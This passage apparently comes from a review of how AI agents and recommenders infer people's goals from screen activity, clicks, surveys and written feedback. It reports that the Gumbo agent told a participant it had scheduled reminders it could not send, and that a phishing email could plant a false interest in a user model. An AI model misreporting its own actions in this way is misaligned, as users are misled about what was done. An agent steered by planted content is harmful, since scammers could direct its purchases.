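Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-three chance that the woman is redoing her kitchen and would welcome help with it. If B is 3, M is 1, and the harm from an unwanted list of tilers is 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so the system should offer the list. If the system would order tiles instead, and the harm from an unwanted order is 20, the threshold is 20/24, or about 83%, so it should not place the order.

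Gumbo's language model estimated the probability, the benefit and both costs, so the rule is only as reliable as those estimates. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also barred Gumbo outright from doing anything it couldn't undo. It could look for places to rent a suit, for example, but not order one. Even so, one participant received a message from Gumbo saying that it had scheduled reminders, when it had no way to send them.

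An agent that learns from whatever is on the screen can also be manipulated. In the email test, a General User Model read a phishing message and recorded its contents as one of the person's interests, with fairly high confidence. If an agent that could spend money relied on that record, a scammer might influence what it bought without persuading its owner.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop agent that builds on General User Models and is designed to learn from experience when a person wants help. Coco treats accepted offers of help as successes and dismissed offers as mistakes. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent but the person then got stuck, repeated the same step many times or asked an AI model for help. Without this check, it could avoid mistakes by never offering anything.

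Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored its timing from 0 to 1, with lower scores when it made unwanted offers or people had to ask for help. The average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On one researcher's computer, Coco learned to help when he was filling in an unfinished part of a document and to stay silent when he was scrolling through it. These results are promising, but there was no comparison group, and the score may have risen because people became more tolerant of the offers or stopped asking for help. Even at 0.52, Coco's timing was still often bad, though bad timing matters less for a suggestion than for an email sent in someone's name.

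### Privacy filters

Inferring goals this way means recording things that people would not show to most of their friends. The systems use several kinds of protection:

- **Removing sensitive data.** Tempo reads the text in each screenshot on the person's own computer and deletes screenshots that contain details such as card numbers. People can also exclude programs and websites or pause the recording.
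- **Checking what the person would expect.** General User Models and Tempo ask a language model whether an observation fits what the person normally shares, and with whom. They should block a banking password, for example.
- **Avoiding sensitive subjects.** Pinterest filters both the model's input and the names it writes, and tells it not to infer anything about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.
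- **Keeping data on the person's computer.** Coco's observing model runs on a single consumer graphics card, so screenshots don't have to leave the machine.

These filters are imperfect. People flagged 7 of the 180 statements from the email test as violations of their privacy, in some cases because the system had named their friends. In the screenshot test, a General User Model treated one person's sensitive topics as acceptable to store because she had discussed them with other people. Sapkota and colleagues didn't measure what Tempo's filters removed or missed.

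Inferences can be more sensitive than the data behind them. No single screenshot shows that someone is unhappy in their job, but a General User Model inferred this about one participant, who confirmed it. A filter that checks only screenshots would miss this kind of disclosure. Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting inferred goals as carefully as passwords.

Filtering also limits which goals a system can infer. If it ignores everything about health, it can't help a woman who spends her evenings reading about her mother's illness, and it may infer from the rest of her log that she has no particular goal. She could give it access to more, but such controls depend on people remembering that the system is running. Participants in both the General User Model and Tempo studies forgot that the systems were recording them.

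## How can inferences from browsing be checked and corrected?

A developer can find errors in an observation model by deliberately varying what people see or by asking them. Both methods provide information that ordinary browsing logs don't contain, which is why collecting more of those logs can't fix a wrong model.

### Showing some things at random

A platform can randomise a small share of what it shows. Suppose a feed serves a million sessions a day and swaps the first and fifth items in 5,000 of them, chosen at random. As in the earlier example, people examine those positions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the two items have relevances of 0.5 and 0.2.

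The ratio of the better item's click rates in the two places equals the ratio of the examination rates, which is 3. With 5,000 swapped sessions, the estimate would usually fall between 2.8 and 3.2. The two items together get 0.51 clicks per session in the normal order and 0.33 when swapped, so the test loses about 900 clicks out of 510,000, or less than 0.2%. If the feed had put the items in the wrong order, the swapped sessions would average more clicks than the others, which would reveal the mistake. The measured ratio can also supply the propensities for inverse-propensity weighting.

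A platform can randomise which items appear as well as where they appear. After the woman skipped the pension article, the platform might stop showing her anything about pensions, and then it could never learn from its log that she would have opened a better article. Random items give it a chance to find out. But if 1% of the couple of hundred items she saw that evening were random, only about two would be, and probably neither would be about pensions. Randomisation is therefore much better for measuring what people have in common, such as the effect of position, than for finding one person's goals. It also can't show whether people endorse what they click on.

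Random selection can also expose weaknesses in a recommender. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a prompt on the MovieLens homepage that asked people how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Some were chosen at random from the hundred films that the recommender ranked highest for that person. For those films, the recommender's predictions correlated at only 0.21 with people's later ratings, compared with 0.54 in a broader sample. Predictions for the top films were all similar, which makes a low correlation more likely, but people's own guesses about the same films correlated at 0.64 with their later ratings. The recommender was therefore weak at ordering its best candidates, which it has to do whenever it fills a page.

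*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used random pairs of AI answers from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Random pairing prevents a model from looking good just because it was compared with weak ones. People's tastes differed mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting. The comparisons show which answers people choose, but someone who picks the more confident answer may not, on reflection, want confidence.

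### Predicting survey answers

Surveys can ask directly whether people value what they saw, but no platform can ask about every item. Some platforms ask about a small sample and train a model to predict the other answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for short videos:

1. The platform chooses viewing sessions at random and asks how well a video matches the person's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
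2. Analysts weight the answers to allow for people who are less likely to respond.
3. They convert each answer to a yes or no and train a small model to predict it, using the main ranking model's existing predictions and other information about the person and video.
4. The ranking system gives videos a modest boost if the small model predicts a good match and moves them down if it predicts a poor one.

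The table compares the survey model with the rule of thumb that Meta had used to identify interests.

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| All videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that really were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

By these figures, about 39% of the videos were matches, so always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model was clearly better, although more than a third of its predicted matches were wrong.

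In a live test with over 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings are encouraging, but a system trained to predict survey answers should do well on surveys. The system also relies heavily on behaviour, so if two people behave the same way but only one endorses what she watched, it may not be able to tell them apart.

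The choice of question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions on a large social media platform, collecting at least 58,000 answers to each. They asked people whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, answers about returning correlated more strongly with interest (0.65 on average) than with whether the video was worth people's time (0.51). For subjects such as learning and DIY, they correlated more strongly with whether it was worth people's time (0.69) than with interest (0.55).

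The question about returning was the best predictor of whether people came back the next day. A ranking that used it also improved engagement and return rates in a 14-day test. But the woman with the feed might expect to return for celebrity gossip and wish she wouldn't. Asking whether something was worth her time seems better for inferring the values she endorses.

### Who answers?

Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, including after videos that people had skipped. The answers give some direct evidence about reactions that a log can't show. Without such evidence, researchers have to estimate those reactions using the four-group correction for missing reactions. Bakhshi and colleagues then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the wider group in age, region, activity and time on the platform.

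Weighting survey answers can't correct for differences that the platform hasn't recorded. Suppose half of the viewers of the same age and with the same habits liked a video. If 4% of those who liked it answer the survey but only 2% of the others do, two-thirds of the answers will be favourable. Giving more weight to underrepresented ages or habits won't help, because the viewers who liked the video have the same age and habits as those who didn't.

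Pinterest used surveys to ask how visually pleasing images were, a question on which people are more likely to agree. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images (*Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*). They trained a model to predict which of two images on the same topic had the higher average rating. In live tests, people had fewer sessions with low-quality content and more in which they found what they were looking for.

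Kapil and colleagues say this method wouldn't suit personal relevance, because the rating would depend on the person and the occasion as well as the image. Averaging ten people's answers would remove the individual differences that a system needs to infer goals. A measure of general appeal could still help interpret behaviour. If nearly everyone looks at a beautiful kitchen for a long time, the woman's long look is weaker evidence that she is planning one.

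### Learning what each person's signals mean

Survey models usually learn one relationship between behaviour and answers from many people. Interaction-grounded learning tries to work out what a reaction means for each person. A system chooses what to show, observes a reaction whose meaning it doesn't know, and learns which reactions indicate success. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates this with Lassie, a newly adopted dog whose owner wants to learn what she likes. The method needs two conditions:

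- Lassie must rarely like things that her owner chooses at random.
- Her reactions must depend consistently on whether she likes something.

Reactions that rarely follow random choices are then candidates for signs of liking. Lassie barks at most things, so barking probably isn't one.

The same reasoning applies to browsing. Suppose 5% of randomly chosen items serve one of a woman's goals, and she gives a long look to 30% of random items. Even if she gives a long look to every useful item, only one in six of her long looks will be at a useful item. For someone who gives a long look to only 6% of random items, that share could be as high as five in six. A long look could therefore be much stronger evidence from someone who gives fewer of them.

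A rare reaction can also indicate strong dislike. If Lassie shakes only when she hears a lawnmower, a system that recognises only liking and not liking might treat shaking as success and seek out lawnmowers. A version called IGL-P therefore adds a third state for strong dislike and uses some labelled examples to distinguish it from strong liking. In a feed, these examples could be items that people hide or report.

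AIhub reports that IGL-P received as much positive feedback as Microsoft's hand-tuned system for recommending images to Windows users, and less negative feedback. In an experiment with Facebook news data, readers of different pages used emoji reactions differently. IGL-P gave more consistent results across groups than Facebook's earlier reward formulas, which served some groups much better than others.

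Both conditions can fail in a feed. If a recommender already shows someone mostly things she likes, success isn't rare, so the system would also need to show her some random items. Her reactions may also be inconsistent, since a long look can mean interest one evening and tiredness the next. Even when the method works, it may identify what excites her rather than what she endorses.

### What people say in their own words

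When a woman clicks on a photo of a tiled kitchen, the log doesn't show whether she likes the tiles, the light or the size of the room. She could settle this in a few words. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions from descriptions of people's tastes with collaborative filtering, which makes predictions for one person from the behaviour of many. Predictions from text were much better when a system had little history for a person and remained competitive as the history grew, but combining the two methods worked best.

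Cruz and colleagues reason that people form preferences about the features of items, not the items. If the woman writes that she wants old-looking tiles that are easy to clean, her description applies to thousands of tiles she has never seen, while a click is direct evidence about only one. The researchers also had a language model turn the descriptions into a short table of features, which kept most of the predictive information. A person could check and correct such a table fairly easily, as Tempo's users did with their inferred goals.

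*Textual User Taste* (2026) found that text helped less in predicting what people listen to. Generated taste profiles did worse than behavioural data when used alone, but improved predictions when added to it. The study also tested whether the profiles were specific to each person. It scored a language model's predictions by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct item, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always second would score 0.5. A person's own profile raised the score from 0.656 to 0.776, while someone else's lowered it to 0.477.

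This is a useful check against the Barnum effect, because a description vague enough to fit anyone would help even if it were written about someone else. It doesn't show that every statement in a profile is true, or that people endorse what they listen to. Profiles generated from behaviour also lack the outside information that people can include when they describe themselves.

People who volunteer descriptions or reviews are a self-selected group, so a system trained on their words may work less well for those who rarely write anything. The clear feedback people volunteer also tends to be negative. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages to AI chatbots. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. A system that learned only from clear comments would judge people to be much less satisfied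 than one that also learned from those who carried on with the conversation.

Complaints can be misleading even when their meaning is clear. Some people objected when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such cases in a dataset of 186,000. This small correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also reduced the model's accuracy in preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless, from 97% to 72%.

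People can also change what a system does by telling it what they want. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose a way to control recommenders through requests in ordinary language. The woman could ask for more about pensions, and the system could act on her request even if she had skipped every pension article so far.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

A developer with clicks, survey answers and written requests has to decide how much weight to give each. Baur and colleagues avoid setting these weights by hand. Their method, MAVRL, multiplies together the probabilities from its separate observation models:

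P(reward | all feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(choices | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(stops | reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(reward) is the probability before any feedback. In the model for ratings, the gap between 3 and 4 stars can be larger than the gap between 4 and 5.

In the first worked example, a long look on an idle evening raised the probability of a goal only from 20% to 23%. Suppose the goal is a new kitchen and the woman also searches for local tilers. If she is ten times as likely to make this search when she has the goal as when she doesn't, the probability rises to 75%. The search therefore counts for far more than the look, without anyone having to set a weight.

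MAVRL was tested on simulated tasks, where a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. On a grid with a cliff, agents trained on all four kinds of feedback (comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops) scored 100, compared with 84 for the best single kind. But in a simulated Moon landing, the combination scored 93.5, while demonstrations alone scored 115.7. The combinations also used more feedback in total than the single kinds. When Baur and colleagues kept the total constant, combinations still did at least as well as the best single kind on the control tasks, but on the grids one informative kind often did better than a combination.

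Combining different kinds of feedback also protected against some wrong assumptions. In the two grids covered by the main results, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when its model of comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong, but only 38 to 50% when its model of demonstrations was wrong. Demonstrations are probably the kind of feedback most like a browsing log, since both record what someone did step by step. Adding surveys may therefore not correct an estimate if the model of browsing is badly wrong. The feedback was simulated, so the tests didn't include real people's biases.

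### When is a question worth the interruption?

Asking people directly can improve predictions of what they will like. In a MovieLens study by Chen and colleagues, people's guesses about unseen films had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.59 for the best trained model and 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions. Adding the guess to the models' other inputs reduced their squared error by 26%. A person's earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the film itself.

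People's advantage over the trained models was smaller for some purposes. When putting one person's films in order, people were right 72% of the time and the models 64 to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. On older films with many ratings, the models did as well as people or better. The sample was also selective, because only 551 of 26,020 guesses were followed by a suitable rating, and people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy.

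People left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and MovieLens had to show about 106 prompts for every guess. The prompts sat in a row on the homepage, where people could ignore them. Showing that many would be unacceptable if each one interrupted someone.

An assistant can compare the benefit of an answer with the cost of the interruption, using the same quantities as Gumbo's rule for offering help: p (the probability that the person wants help), B (the benefit of wanted help), F (the cost of unwanted help) and M (the cost of silence when she wanted help). Without asking, the assistant either helps or stays silent, whichever is better on average. A truthful answer would let it help only when she wants help. The expected gain from that answer is the smaller of

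(1 − p) · F and p · (B + M)

The first amount is what the assistant saves by not giving unwanted help it would otherwise have given. The second is what it gains by giving wanted help it would otherwise have withheld.

Suppose again that B is 3 and M is 1, and that F is 1 for a list of tilers and 20 for an order of tiles. The table shows what an answer from the woman would be worth.

| Chance that she wants the help | Gain from asking about the list | Gain from asking about the order |
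|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.00 |

If an interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant shouldn't ask anything at 2%. At 33%, either question is worth asking. At 90%, it should offer the list without asking, but should still ask before ordering tiles. A question has no value here if its answer wouldn't change what the assistant does, even if it might reveal a lot about her.

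Asking is less worthwhile if people often ignore the question. If the woman has only a one-in-four chance of answering, the gain from asking about the list at 33% falls from 0.67 to 0.17, which is too little to justify interrupting her. The calculation also relies on the assistant's estimate of p. If the assistant is wrongly sure that she has no plans for her kitchen, it will never ask the question that could correct it. Asking a few people at random, as survey researchers do, would help reveal such errors.

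She may not know the answer. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents ask clarifying questions as if people already had well-formed preferences, when people often need help forming them. If the woman is unsure whether she wants a new kitchen, the assistant could show her what a small renovation and a full one would involve. Her reaction might be more informative than a yes or no, but the assistant's choice of examples could influence what she decides she wants.
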